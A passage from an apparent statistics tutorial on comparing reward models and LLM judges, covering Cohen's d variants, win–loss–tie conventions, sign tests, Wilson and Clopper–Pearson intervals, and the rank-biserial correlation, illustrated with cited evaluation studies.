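Averaging ten runs raises d_z by two thirds but hardly changes d_av. The denominator of d_av reflects mostly variation between prompts, so reducing the noise between runs has little effect on it. The denominator of d_z is the standard deviation of the paired differences, where most of the prompt effect cancels out and noise makes up a large share of what remains. Two papers that test the same metric on the same pairs can therefore report quite different values of d_z if one averages more runs.

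d_av is not always the better measure. The same analysis found that d_av varies less across studies if the true d_av is unrelated to the correlation and the number of trials, but d_z varies less if the true d_z is unrelated to them. Data from a single experiment can't show which assumption is right.

An experimenter can judge a reward model's d_z against that of a simple metric, such as answer length, on the same pairs instead of using Cohen's labels. A d_z of 0.6 is unimpressive if length alone has a d_z of 0.5, but it means more if length has a d_z near zero.

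The mean difference in points also helps when readers know the scale. In *PsyAgent*, Meng and Chen (2026) had people rate dialogues from 1 to 7, comparing a language model with and without their method for giving it a personality. They give the formula for d_z and report its value with the mean difference, a Wilcoxon p-value and a confidence interval for the mean. In a set of 30 workplace dialogues, naturalness rose by 0.25 points, with a d_z of 0.38, and consistency of character rose by 0.72 points, with a d_z of 0.85. Readers can see from the mean differences that even the larger gain is less than one point on the scale. The results table omits the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings, so readers cannot calculate d_av.

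### How one large win changes d

Pair 11 lowers d_z just as it lowers t, since t is d_z multiplied by √12. The table shows what happens if the rejected output in that pair scores higher or lower and nothing else changes.

*Effect of the difference in pair 11 on three versions of Cohen's d*

| Difference in pair 11 | Correlation | d_z | d_av | d_rm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
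| 40 (actual) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 70 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

When the win grows from 12 points to 40, d_z falls for the same reason as t, but d_av rises. The larger win changes only one of the two standard deviations averaged in d_av, the one for the rejected scores. The average standard deviation rises by less than a quarter, while the mean difference rises by about half.

The three versions therefore agree closely in the actual data only because of pair 11. If that pair had been a 12-point win, the correlation between the paired scores would be 0.81 and d_z would be more than 1.5 times d_av. An experimenter who reports only one version should at least check how much it changes when the most extreme pair is left out. The rank-biserial correlation, which uses only ranks, is 0.79 whether pair 11 is a 12-point or a 40-point win.

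### A study of corrupted preference labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used d_z to measure how much wrong preference labels damage a reward model. The study draws on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. In its first experiment, 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justified some of their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the time.

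Wu then trained reward models on a public set of 160,800 preference pairs after randomly swapping the labels of some pairs. For each of 8,552 test pairs, he calculated the margin, the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. The effect size compares the margins of a model trained on clean labels with those of a model trained on partly swapped labels. Each paired difference is a difference between two margins, whereas in a preference-discrimination experiment it is the margin itself.

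*Effect of swapped training labels on a small reward model*

| Labels swapped | d_z | "Cohen's d" in the paper's summary table | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.362 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.424 | 0.42 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.444 | 0.44 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0.447 | 0.45 | 17.4 |

Wu calls the effect at 10% "medium" and gives its p-value as approximately zero. The d_z of 0.362 lies between Cohen's values for small (0.2) and medium (0.5). The p-value is tiny mostly because there are 8,552 pairs, which give a t of about 33 (0.362 × √8,552). With twelve pairs, the same d_z would give a t of 1.25, which is far from significant.

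The d_z hardly rises between 20% and 50% swapped labels, even though a model trained with half its labels swapped picks the better answer no more often than chance. This is because d_z measures how consistent a change is relative to its size. If bad labels shrank every margin by the same percentage, the differences between clean and corrupted margins would be a fixed fraction of the clean margins. Their mean and standard deviation would change in proportion, so d_z would be the same for a 10% loss as for a total loss. The mean margin is a better measure of the damage, and by Wu's fitted curve it halves when about 16% of the labels are wrong.

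At 50%, the corrupted model's margins cluster around zero, so subtracting them from the clean model's changes little. The d_z of 0.447 should therefore be close to the clean model's d_z for distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones, which is the figure that would be reported for a preference-discrimination experiment.

The methods section names d_z as the main effect size and adds an unpaired d "for comparability". The summary table has a row labelled only "Cohen's d", with no formula, but its values almost match d_z and are probably d_z again. The clean model and the 50% model disagreed about which answer was better in 44% of test pairs, close to the 50% expected from unrelated models, so their margins can be only weakly correlated. With no correlation, an unpaired d would be √2 times d_z, or 0.63. Allowing for a weak correlation, it should be about 0.6 for the 50% model, not 0.45.

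## Counting wins, losses and ties

A win–loss–tie count uses only the direction of each paired difference, not its size, so it involves no standard deviation. For the twelve invented pairs, the count is 9 wins, 2 losses and 1 tie, written 9–2–1.

The win rate depends on how pair 12 is counted, since both of its outputs scored 66. The three usual conventions give rates with different meanings. Counting the tie as a failure gives the share of all pairs in which the metric identified the preferred output. Dropping the tie gives that share among only the pairs with unequal scores. Counting it as half a win gives the expected accuracy of someone who follows the metric and tosses a coin when the scores are equal.

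*Summaries of 9 wins, 2 losses and 1 tie*

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, tie as a failure | 9 / 12 | 75% |
| Win rate, half credit | 9.5 / 12 | 79% |
| Win rate, tie dropped | 9 / 11 | 82% |
| Win ratio | 9 / 2 | 4.5 |
| Win odds | 9.5 / 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Net win share | (9 − 2) / 12 | 58% |

The last three summaries come from clinical trials. Stuart Pocock and colleagues introduced the win ratio in 2012 for trials in which some outcomes matter more than others. In a heart-failure trial, for example, they match each treated patient with an untreated patient at similar risk and check which died first. If that doesn't settle it, they check which was hospitalized first. If neither comparison settles it, the pair is a tie. The win ratio is the treatment's wins divided by its losses.

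Because the win ratio leaves out ties, it can be large even when most pairs are tied. Statisticians later proposed the win odds, which add half of the ties to the wins and half to the losses before dividing wins by losses. The net win share, which trial statisticians call the net benefit, subtracts losses from wins and divides the difference by the number of all pairs, including ties.

The win ratio, win odds and net win share add no information to the win rates. The win ratio is the win rate with ties dropped, written as odds (82% to 18%). The win odds are the half-credit rate written as odds, and the net win share is twice the half-credit rate minus 100%.

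### Why to print all three counts

The conventions differ by only 7 percentage points when one pair in twelve is tied, but they can give very different impressions when there are many ties. In the medical experiment by Chen and colleagues, where a judge compared reference answers with slightly damaged copies, most pairs were ties.

*The medical experiment under different conventions*

| Rubric given to the judge | Ties as failures | Half credit | Ties dropped | Win ratio | Net win share |
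|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Chen and colleagues' system | 38% | 69% | 100% | none | 38% |
| Written by GPT-4o in one step | 30% | 65% | 97% | 30 | 29% |
| No rubric | 19% | 58% | 87% | 6.6 | 16% |

If ties are dropped, the judge without a rubric scores 87%, although it reached a decision on only about a fifth of the pairs. If ties count as failures, even with the best rubric the judge scores 38%, which looks worse than guessing although it never preferred the damaged answer. The win ratio for the best rubric is undefined because there are no losses to divide by.

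A paper should therefore report all three counts, such as "9 wins, 2 losses, 1 tie". Readers can then calculate every summary above, run a significance test, and compare papers that use different conventions. An 82% win rate alone doesn't show how many ties there were. The counts also take up less space than an explanation of the convention.

### The sign test

The sign test, one of the oldest significance tests, checks whether wins outnumber losses by more than expected by chance. In 1710 John Arbuthnot used the same reasoning on 82 years of London birth records, in which boys outnumbered girls every year.

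The calculation treats each decided pair as a coin toss. Eleven tosses have 2,048 equally likely patterns. One has no losses, 11 have one loss and 55 have two, so 67 patterns are at least as favourable to the metric as the observed result. Another 67 are at least as extreme in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 134/2,048, or 0.065.

The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.019 for the same pairs because both losses were small, at 2 and 5 points. The sign test ignores the size of the differences, so it would give 0.065 even if the two losses had been the largest differences in the data.

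The sign test usually has less power than the t-test because it ignores the size of the differences. If the differences are normally distributed and the sample is large, it needs about 157 pairs to match a t-test on 100. If the distribution has very heavy tails, it can need fewer pairs than the t-test, because a huge difference counts no more than a small one. In Arawjo's simulations, it had about 10 percentage points less power than the t-test on continuous scores.

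The sign test assumes only that the pairs are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, an untied pair is equally likely to be a win or a loss. The sizes of the differences don't have to be comparable across prompts, so the test suits experiments in which every prompt has its own rubric and point total. It also works when a judge returns a verdict without a score.

The p-value can take only a few values. With eleven decided pairs, one loss gives 0.012 and two give 0.065, and no value in between is possible. A metric must win all of six, seven or eight decided pairs to reach 0.05. It can lose one of nine, ten or eleven pairs, two of twelve, five of twenty or nine of thirty and still reach it.

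*MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) describes a tool that compiles a public figure's work into a file for an AI agent to load. On 20 questions about obscure passages, an agent with the file answered all 20, while an agent given the results of a keyword search over the same pages answered 15, 16, 16 or 17, depending on which of four language models graded the answers. The agent with the file therefore won three to five questions, lost none and tied the rest. Five wins and no losses give a sign-test p-value of 0.0625, and three wins and no losses give 0.25, so Kassis reports that the sample is too small to separate the two methods.

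### The dispute over dropping ties

The sign test normally drops ties, as Wilcoxon recommended for the signed-rank test. Critics object that a metric with 9 wins, 2 losses and 100 ties gets the same p-value as one with the same wins and losses but only 1 tie, although the first metric is nearly useless for choosing between outputs.

The objection is right about usefulness, but the p-value is exact however many ties there were. Under the null hypothesis, wins and losses are equally likely, and a tie favours neither. Once the number of ties is known, the wins among the remaining pairs therefore behave like heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The hundred ties should be included in the win rate, where counting each as half a win lowers the figure to 53%.

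The alternatives also have problems. Splitting the hundred ties equally would turn 9–2 into 59–52, with a p-value of about 0.57. This treats the ties as a hundred extra coin tosses that happened to split evenly, so it assumes far more random variation than the data contain. Deciding each tie with a real coin toss avoids this but makes the result depend on the coin. In the invented data, the p-value would be 0.039 if pair 12 became a win and 0.146 if it became a loss.

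Counting ties as failures and testing the win rate against 50% is worse, because a metric that can't discriminate wins fewer than half its pairs when some are ties. The best rubric in the medical experiment had roughly 97 wins and no losses in 254 pairs (assuming one pair per conversation), yet by this test the judge would have done significantly worse than chance.

A more serious alternative is the trinomial test, which Bian, McAleer and Wong proposed in 2011. It treats every pair as a win, a loss or a tie and estimates the probability of a tie from the data. If each of the invented pairs had a 1 in 12 chance of being a tie, wins and losses would differ by at least seven with probability 0.045, which is below the usual cut-off. This p-value is lower than the sign test's because the number of ties can now vary. With ten or twelve decided pairs, the gap between wins and losses is always even,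 so it must be at least eight to count. The p-value is no longer exact, though, because it relies on a tie probability estimated from one tie.

The choice of method can therefore determine whether this result is significant at the 0.05 level, which is another reason to decide in advance how to treat ties.

### A study that chose the sign test in advance

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that controls the model's input and tools. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two configurations of one harness, using the same model and tasks for both. The control keeps the full history in the model's input until the context window (the amount of text the model can process at once) is full. The treatment shortens old tool output as the window fills and intervenes when the model repeats itself.

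Each task has tests that fail before the agent's repair and should pass after it. The score is the share of those tests that pass after the repair. Subtracting the control's score from the treatment's gives one paired difference per task, as in a preference experiment.

Lewis excluded the ties and used an exact two-sided sign test. This test directly addresses the hypothesis, fixed before the comparisons, about which configuration does better on more tasks. It does not require the differences to be normally or symmetrically distributed, and it counts each decided task once, however many tests the task has. Lewis acknowledges that the p-value does not measure the size of the difference and reports the mean scores to show it.

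*Treatment against control on 169 coding tasks*

| Context window (tokens) | Wins–losses–ties | Sign test p | Mean difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 42–6–121 | below 0.0001 | 21.1 (14.1 to 28.3) |
| 43,008 | 21–10–138 | 0.071 | 6.4 (0.5 to 12.4) |
| 262,144 | 9–8–152 | 1 | −0.3 (−4.5 to 3.9) |

In the middle row, the interval for the mean excludes zero but the sign test is not significant. The study's other outcome suggests that the sign test's disregard for the size of differences is not the reason. On complete solutions, a pass/fail measure, the treatment alone solved 20 tasks and the control alone solved 9. All non-tied differences on this measure are the same size, so the test and the interval can be compared directly. The exact p-value is 0.061, yet the interval still excludes zero, running from 0.6 to 13.0 points.

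The exact test and the bootstrap intervals conflict on pass/fail scores because the exact p-value changes in steps. With 29 decided tasks, 20 wins give 0.061 and 21 wins give 0.024, so a nominal 5% cut-off is in effect a 2.4% cut-off. The bootstrap has no such steps, but it is only approximate. A similar effect probably explains most of the conflict in the table.

The ties also show that a p-value is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. With the smallest window, the treatment won 88% of the decided tasks, but 72% of all tasks were ties, so the net win share was 21%. Readers can calculate this because Lewis prints all three counts for each of these comparisons.

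### Intervals for a win rate

Nine wins in eleven decided pairs is an estimate of 82%, and four common methods put different intervals around it.

*95% intervals for 9 wins in 11 decided pairs*

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 59% to 105% |
| Wilson | 52% to 95% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 52% to 95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 48% to 98% |

The normal approximation gives the interval p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the observed win rate and m is the number of decided pairs. Here it produces an impossible upper limit of 105%. If a metric wins all its pairs, the interval has zero width, even though eight wins in eight don't prove that the metric can never lose.

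Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that researchers should stop using this formula on small evaluations. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 evaluations for each rate, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate.

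With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same evenly spread true rates gives coverage of about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three. Much of the shortfall comes from evaluations with all successes or all failures, where the interval has no width. Bootstrap intervals also fell well short of 95%, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to it at every size.

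Wilson's method avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate win rate instead of the observed one. It keeps every candidate within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed rate. With w wins, l losses and m decided pairs, the limits are

(w + z²/2 ± z√(wl/m + z²/4)) / (m + z²)

where z is 1.96. For the invented data, this is (10.92 ± 3.16) / 14.84. The centre is 74%, not 82%, because the formula pulls the estimate towards 50%. For eight wins in eight, it gives 68% to 100%.

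The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It includes every win rate at which the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one is 2.5% or more, and so is the probability of a result at least as low. For example, if the true win rate is 50%, the probability of nine or more wins in eleven decided pairs is 67/2,048, or 3.3%, so the interval for nine wins includes 50%. The two-sided sign test uses the same probabilities, so it is significant at 0.05 exactly when the interval for the decided pairs excludes 50%.

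Wilson's interval excludes 50% because it uses a normal approximation instead of the exact probability. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 15.1 percentage points, so the observed 82% is 2.11 standard errors above 50%, just beyond the cutoff of 1.96.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. This is good advice for describing a win rate, but less useful for deciding whether a metric discriminates. With eleven decided pairs, a metric with no discrimination gets at least nine wins or at least nine losses in 6.5% of experiments, and Wilson's interval wrongly excludes 50% in all of these. The Clopper–Pearson interval wrongly excludes 50% in only 1.2% of experiments. Wilson's error rate is slightly above the nominal 5%, Clopper–Pearson's is far below it, and no simple count-based rule for eleven pairs has an error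 rate between the two.

It is sensible to report the Wilson interval for the win rate with the sign test's p-value, without treating the interval as a second test. In Python, SciPy calculates both from the number of wins and the number of decided pairs.

These intervals assume that each pair is either a success or a failure, so they work if ties are dropped or counted as failures. Counting ties as failures gives 9 successes out of 12 and a Wilson interval of 47% to 91%, but whether that interval includes 50% is not evidence about discrimination. Giving ties half credit adds a third possible value, so entering 9.5 successes out of 12 into the formula gives only a rough answer.

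### Where ties come from

A tie can mean that two outputs do not differ on the metric, but often it results from how the experimenter recorded the scores. Rounding the invented metric's scores to multiples of 5 or 10, for example, would have turned some differences into ties. Experimenters may also set a threshold and count any smaller difference as a tie, as Chen and colleagues did when they told the judge to answer "same" for very close totals.

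*The twelve invented pairs under different scoring rules*

| Rule | Wins–losses–ties | Win rate, half credit | Win rate, ties dropped | Sign test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 9–2–1 | 79% | 82% | 0.065 |
| Scores rounded to the nearest 5 | 8–2–2 | 75% | 80% | 0.109 |
| Scores rounded to the nearest 10 | 5–1–6 | 67% | 83% | 0.219 |
| Differences of 2 or less are ties | 8–1–3 | 79% | 89% | 0.039 |
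| Differences of 5 or less are ties | 6–0–6 | 75% | 100% | 0.031 |

Rounding discards information somewhat arbitrarily. When scores are rounded to the nearest ten, with halves rounded up, the 3-point win in pair 3 still counts as a win because its scores fall on either side of a rounding boundary, while the 7-point win in pair 7 becomes a tie.

Thresholds are riskier because the experimenter can choose them after seeing the data. A threshold of 5 points turns both losses into ties, which leaves only wins among the decided pairs and gives a significant p-value. That threshold may still be reasonable if repeated runs of the metric typically differ by that much, but the experimenter has to set it beforehand.

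Language-model judges that compare two outputs directly can produce another kind of tie, because many experimenters run each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Such a tie could mean that the outputs are about equally good, or that the judge favours whichever output is in a particular position. A judge that always picks the first output would produce a tie on every pair, while one that picks at random would produce ties on about half the pairs and split the rest evenly between wins and losses. Conflicting verdicts are therefore worth reporting separately from ties that the judge itself called.

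### When a judge uses only twenty scores

A scale can be much coarser in practice than its range suggests. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100 for best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. The study used 5,000 prompts with four comparable answers each, and reference scores for every answer.

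The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, roughly as many as if it had scored in multiples of five. As a result, 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied, against 16.1% in the reference scores. When neither the judge nor the reference had a tie, they agreed 67.6% of the time. With half credit for ties, agreement fell to 55.2%, barely better than guessing. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest out of four gave 21.0% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given.

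To test whether the judge could detect differences that its scores did not show, Landesberg gave it 7,000 pairs of answers and asked directly which answer in each pair was better. The instructions allowed a tie only if the answers were truly indistinguishable.

*Separate scores and direct comparison on the same 7,000 pairs*

| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
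| Agreement, ties dropped | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement, half credit | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of possible improvement captured | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Direct comparison looks only slightly better than separate scoring when ties are dropped, but it is 20 percentage points better when ties get half credit, because it picks a winner in far more pairs. The most informative pairs are the 3,662 on which the separate scores tied but the reference preferred one answer. Direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. It would have been right about half the time if those ties had reflected a real inability to tell the answers apart.

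The gain did not carry over to every setting. Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers and used the results to pick the best one. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the possible improvement this way, against 26.2% when it scored each answer separately, and GPT-5 captured 68.6% against 79.8%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they are enough to show that direct comparison does not reliably help. The 7,000 pairs also included 500 easy ones, in which one answer was deliberately bad.

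Other ways of breaking ties helped less. A lower tie rate is an improvement only if the new decisions are better than guesses. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but the judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Landesberg also adjusted the scores of five judges for answer length. This broke ties and slightly improved selection, but it lowered agreement on which answer was better by 3.7 percentage points on average, because length is a poor guide to quality.

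Direct comparison also limits the analysis, because a verdict of "A" or "B" gives no paired difference. The experimenter can run a sign test but not a t-test or a Wilcoxon test, and can't calculate Cohen's d. If the metric's scores will be used elsewhere, such as for a reward in training, the experiment has to test those scores rather than a separate verdict from the same model.

### Ties in the human labels

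In the ties discussed so far, people preferred one output but the metric scored both equally. People can also judge two outputs equally good. Wins and losses are meaningless for such a pair because neither output is preferred, and equal scores are the best result.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished ties in people's judgments from ties in scores. They trained a language model using a small judge model's scores as the reward, then compared its answers with the original model's on 100 questions. Members of the research team chose the better answer without knowing which model wrote it, and GPT-4o scored both answers under a rubric. After excluding pairs that people called tied or unsure and pairs with exactly equal GPT-4o scores, people and GPT-4o agreed on 69 of the remaining 72 pairs (95.8%).

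That figure covers only the clearer cases, because it leaves out 28 of the 100 pairs. Xie and colleagues therefore checked the 13 human ties separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, the GPT-4o scores differed by at most 0.05 in 7 of them and by less than 0.20 in 11. A good metric should show such small differences where people see none. The other two pairs are worth examining, because their GPT-4o scores differed substantially even though the human raters saw no such difference.

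Experimenters can prevent ties in human judgments by making raters choose. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, recommend this for studies where people compare images, because a tie option complicates the statistical model. Their advice suits studies where many people judge the same pair. If 30 observers must choose between two nearly identical images, their votes will split almost evenly, showing that the pair is close.

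When each pair has only one rater, who is forced to choose, a guess is recorded as a preference and can't be distinguished from a real one. Even a perfect metric would match a guess only half the time. If 2 of 12 labels were guesses, a perfect metric would win 11 pairs on average and lose one. In a small preference experiment, the experimenter should therefore let raters declare ties and remove the tied pairs before scoring. The experimenter can report the number of ties and, as Xie and colleagues did, check that the metric's differences on those pairs are small.

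## Reading Cohen's d beside the win rate

A metric with a high d_z usually has a high win rate. If the paired differences follow a normal distribution, an analyst can calculate one from the other. With other distributions, that calculation can be badly wrong, and the metric may then work for ranking outputs but not as a reward, or as a reward but not for ranking.

### Converting d_z to a win rate

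Suppose the paired differences are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The metric wins a pair when D is above zero. Zero lies μ/σ standard deviations below the mean, and μ/σ is d_z, so

P(win) = P(Z > −d_z) = Φ(d_z)

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and Φ(x) is the probability that Z falls below x. The last step holds because the normal curve is symmetric.

*Win probability for normally distributed differences*

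| d | Same prompt, Φ(d_z) | Unpaired formula, Φ(d/√2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 76% |

This probability is called the common language effect size. Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020), in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, suggest reporting it when consistency is the point of interest, partly because readers find it easier to understand than d_z. In one of their hypothetical examples, eight athletes improve over a season with t(7) = 3.54. Dividing t by √8 gives a d_z of 1.25, and Φ(1.25) is 89%. The share of eight athletes who improved can only be a multiple of 12.5%, so the 89% is an estimate from the normal curve, not a count. An experimenter who has the scores should count the wins directly. The conversion is more useful to a reader who has only a published t or d_z.

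For the twelve invented pairs, a d_z of 0.60 predicts a win rate of 72%. The best comparison is the half-credit rate of 79%, because the prediction assumes a normal distribution, which has no exact ties. The prediction is too low because the 40-point win in pair 11 inflates the standard deviation. If that win had been 12 points, d_z would be 0.85 and the prediction 80%.

The unpaired formula gives lower figures because it describes outputs from different prompts. If both sets of scores have standard deviation s and are unrelated, the difference between a random preferred output and a random rejected one has standard deviation √2 × s, so the mean difference is d/√2 of those standard deviations. Two outputs for the same prompt usually have correlated scores, which makes their difference less variable and a win more likely. The formula uses a d based on the spread of the scores, such as d_av.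 Entering d_z by mistake gives 66% for the invented data.

Lakens applies both formulas to his ten pairs of film ratings. The unpaired formula, which treats the ratings as coming from separate groups, gives a 79% chance that the first film scores higher, and the paired formula gives 93%. (The unpaired formula printed in his guide has an extra division by two and would give 87%, but his 79% is correct.) Counting wins and ties gives similar results. Of the 100 possible comparisons between a rating of one film and a rating of the other, the first film wins 67 and ties 23, or 78.5% if a tie counts as half a win. Within the ten pairs, it wins eight and ties two, or 90%.

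### When the two measures disagree

Suppose a metric wins nine pairs by 1 point and loses the tenth by 9. Its win rate is 90%, but the wins and the loss cancel out, so d_z is zero. Another metric ties on seven pairs and wins three by 10 points. It has no losses and a d_z of 0.62, but its win rate is only 30% if ties count as failures, or 65% if each tie counts as half a win.

A positive d_z guarantees a minimum win rate. By Cantelli's inequality, the win rate is at least d_z²/(1 + d_z²) for any distribution of differences, provided the standard deviation is computed by dividing by the number of pairs, not one less. This minimum is 20% for a d_z of 0.5, 50% for 1 and 80% for 2. The metric with seven ties has exactly its minimum win rate, 30%. A low d_z doesn't usefully limit how high the win rate can be, since 99 wins by 1 point and one loss by 99 give a 99% win rate and a d_z of zero.

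The metric with nine narrow wins is better for a user who only ranks outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes best-of-N selection as using a reward model only to rerank answers, so the size of the gap between scores doesn't matter. With two candidates per prompt, that metric would pick the better output in nine of the ten pairs. The metric with seven ties would be right 6.5 times on average, because those seven choices would be made at random. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats a high tie rate as a sign of limited resolution, which weakens fine-grained ranking.

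The win rate may be lower than 90% in use. A 1-point win means little if the metric's scores vary by a point or two between runs. Large errors also matter more when there are more candidates. Suppose one answer in ten has a flaw that raises its score above that of every sound answer. The metric would then pick a flawed answer whenever the set contains one, which happens 19% of the time with two candidates and 81% of the time with sixteen.

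The size of the gaps matters more when the score is used as a reward in reinforcement learning. This training makes a language model more likely to produce outputs that score above average, and in many versions a larger gap has a larger effect. The metric with nine narrow wins then gives its strongest signal on the one pair it gets wrong. The metric with seven ties gives no signal on those prompts but a strong, correct one on the other three. Some training methods divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. A 1-point win then has about as much influence as a 9-point loss, so the win rate is again the more relevant figure.

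*RewardBench 2* found that a reward model's accuracy is a good guide to its usefulness in best-of-N selection, but necessary rather than sufficient for reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason. Training speed depends on the reward variance, which measures how much the reward differs among the outputs that the language model is likely to produce. It equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two such outputs. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

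(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Dividing every score by 10 would leave the win rate and d_z unchanged but make the reward variance 100 times smaller. The minimum training time would then be about 4.6 times as long. Developers can undo a change of scale by normalising the rewards, as Razin and colleagues do in their experiments. A reward model that gives nearly equal scores to all the likely outputs is harder to fix, even if it always ranks them correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. Their proof uses a simplified language model with a separate parameter for every output, but their experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. The same reward model can also produce a high variance for one language model and a low variance for another, so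 no statistic from a fixed set of preference pairs can show whether a language model will learn well from it.

d_z depends on both the size of the differences and how consistent they are. A user who needs a reward should therefore also look at the mean difference in points and the spread of the differences.

Preference labels also don't show how large a gap should be. They can confirm that the 40-point gap in pair 11 has the right direction, but not that 40 is a sensible number. In a related argument about evaluating models that generate text, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both people's preferences and how often each output occurs. Average reward is equivalent only under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one output to the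 other. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, then under this model they must prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Real preferences may not follow this rule. To check the size of the gaps, an experimenter can have several people rate each pair and see whether larger gaps go with larger majorities.

### The rank-biserial correlation

The win rate gives every decided pair the same weight, while the mean difference in d_z weights each pair by its points. The rank-biserial correlation is a compromise that weights each pair by its rank in the Wilcoxon test. If W₊ is the rank sum of the wins and W₋ that of the losses, then

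r = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋)

The statistic r runs from −1, when every decided pair is a loss, to 1, when every one is a win. For the invented data, r is (59 − 7)/66 = 0.79. Weighting the decided pairs equally would give (9 − 2)/11 = 0.64, and weighting them by points would give (89 − 7)/96 = 0.85.

*Three effect sizes on four sets of differences*

| Differences | Wins–losses–ties | Win rate, half credit | d_z | Rank-biserial correlation |
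|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twelve invented pairs | 9–2–1 | 79% | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| The same, with pair 11 a loss by 40 | 8–3–1 | 71% | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Nine wins by 1, one loss by 9 | 9–1–0 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Seven ties, three wins by 10 | 3–0–7 | 65% | 0.62 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the nine narrow wins share ranks 1 to 9, so each gets rank 5, and the loss gets rank 10. The loss therefore counts twice as much as a win, although it is nine times as large in points. The last row has a perfect correlation because the calculation drops the ties, so a paper that reports r should also report the number of ties. Keeping the ties in the ranking and splitting their ranks equally between wins and losses would lower r to 0.49.

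Small samples also produce large values by chance. With eleven decided pairs, a metric that doesn't discriminate has an r beyond ±0.34 about 30% of the time.

Some papers report the rank-biserial correlation on a different scale. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 language models how strongly they agreed with statements about utilitarian ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. They compared each model's answers with the average human answer on two sets of statements. On the set about caring for everyone impartially, GPT-4 averaged 3.64 and people averaged 3.65. Cohen's d was −0.01, but the appendix lists a rank-biserial correlation of 0.51, which would be a large effect on a scale from −1 to 1.

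The 30 listed correlations all lie between 0.51 and 0.95, although 16 of the values of d are negative. This suggests that each one is the larger rank sum divided by the total, a share that runs from 0.5 for no effect to 1. With no ties, the positive differences' share of the rank sum equals the share of pairwise averages of the differences that are positive. For normal data, an average of two differences has the same mean as one difference but a standard deviation √2 times smaller, so the larger share should be about Φ(√2 × |d|). This formula comes within 0.1 of all 30 listed values, which also fits this reading. For Claude 3 Opus on the same statements, d is −0.49, the formula gives 0.75 and the table lists 0.76.

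To convert such a share to the usual scale, a reader can double it, subtract 1 and take the sign from d. GPT-4's value then becomes −0.02, which agrees with its d. The share probably comes from leaving out the 2 in the formula for the size of r, 1 − 2W/(W₊ + W₋), where W is the smaller rank sum, which SciPy returns by default. Without the 2, the formula gives the larger rank sum's share of the total.

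### The DeepResearch rubric study

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports a win rate and d_z side by side. The researchers wanted to train a language model to write a separate grading rubric for each research question. They collected 5,651 questions and kept the two best long AI-written reports for each, so that the pairs would be hard to separate. At least three of 16 experts judged each pair. Each expert had to choose one report, and the majority choice became the label.

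The researchers split the questions 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. Nearly all their test percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 574, so the test set probably contains 574 pairs. A judge model scored each report on every rubric item, and the weighted average of those scores was the report's total. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred report had the higher total. The last column below, calculated here, shows the win rate that d_z would predict if the differences were normally distributed.

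*Preference accuracy and d_z on the test pairs*

| Scoring method | Accuracy | d_z | Φ(d_z) |
|---|---|---|---|
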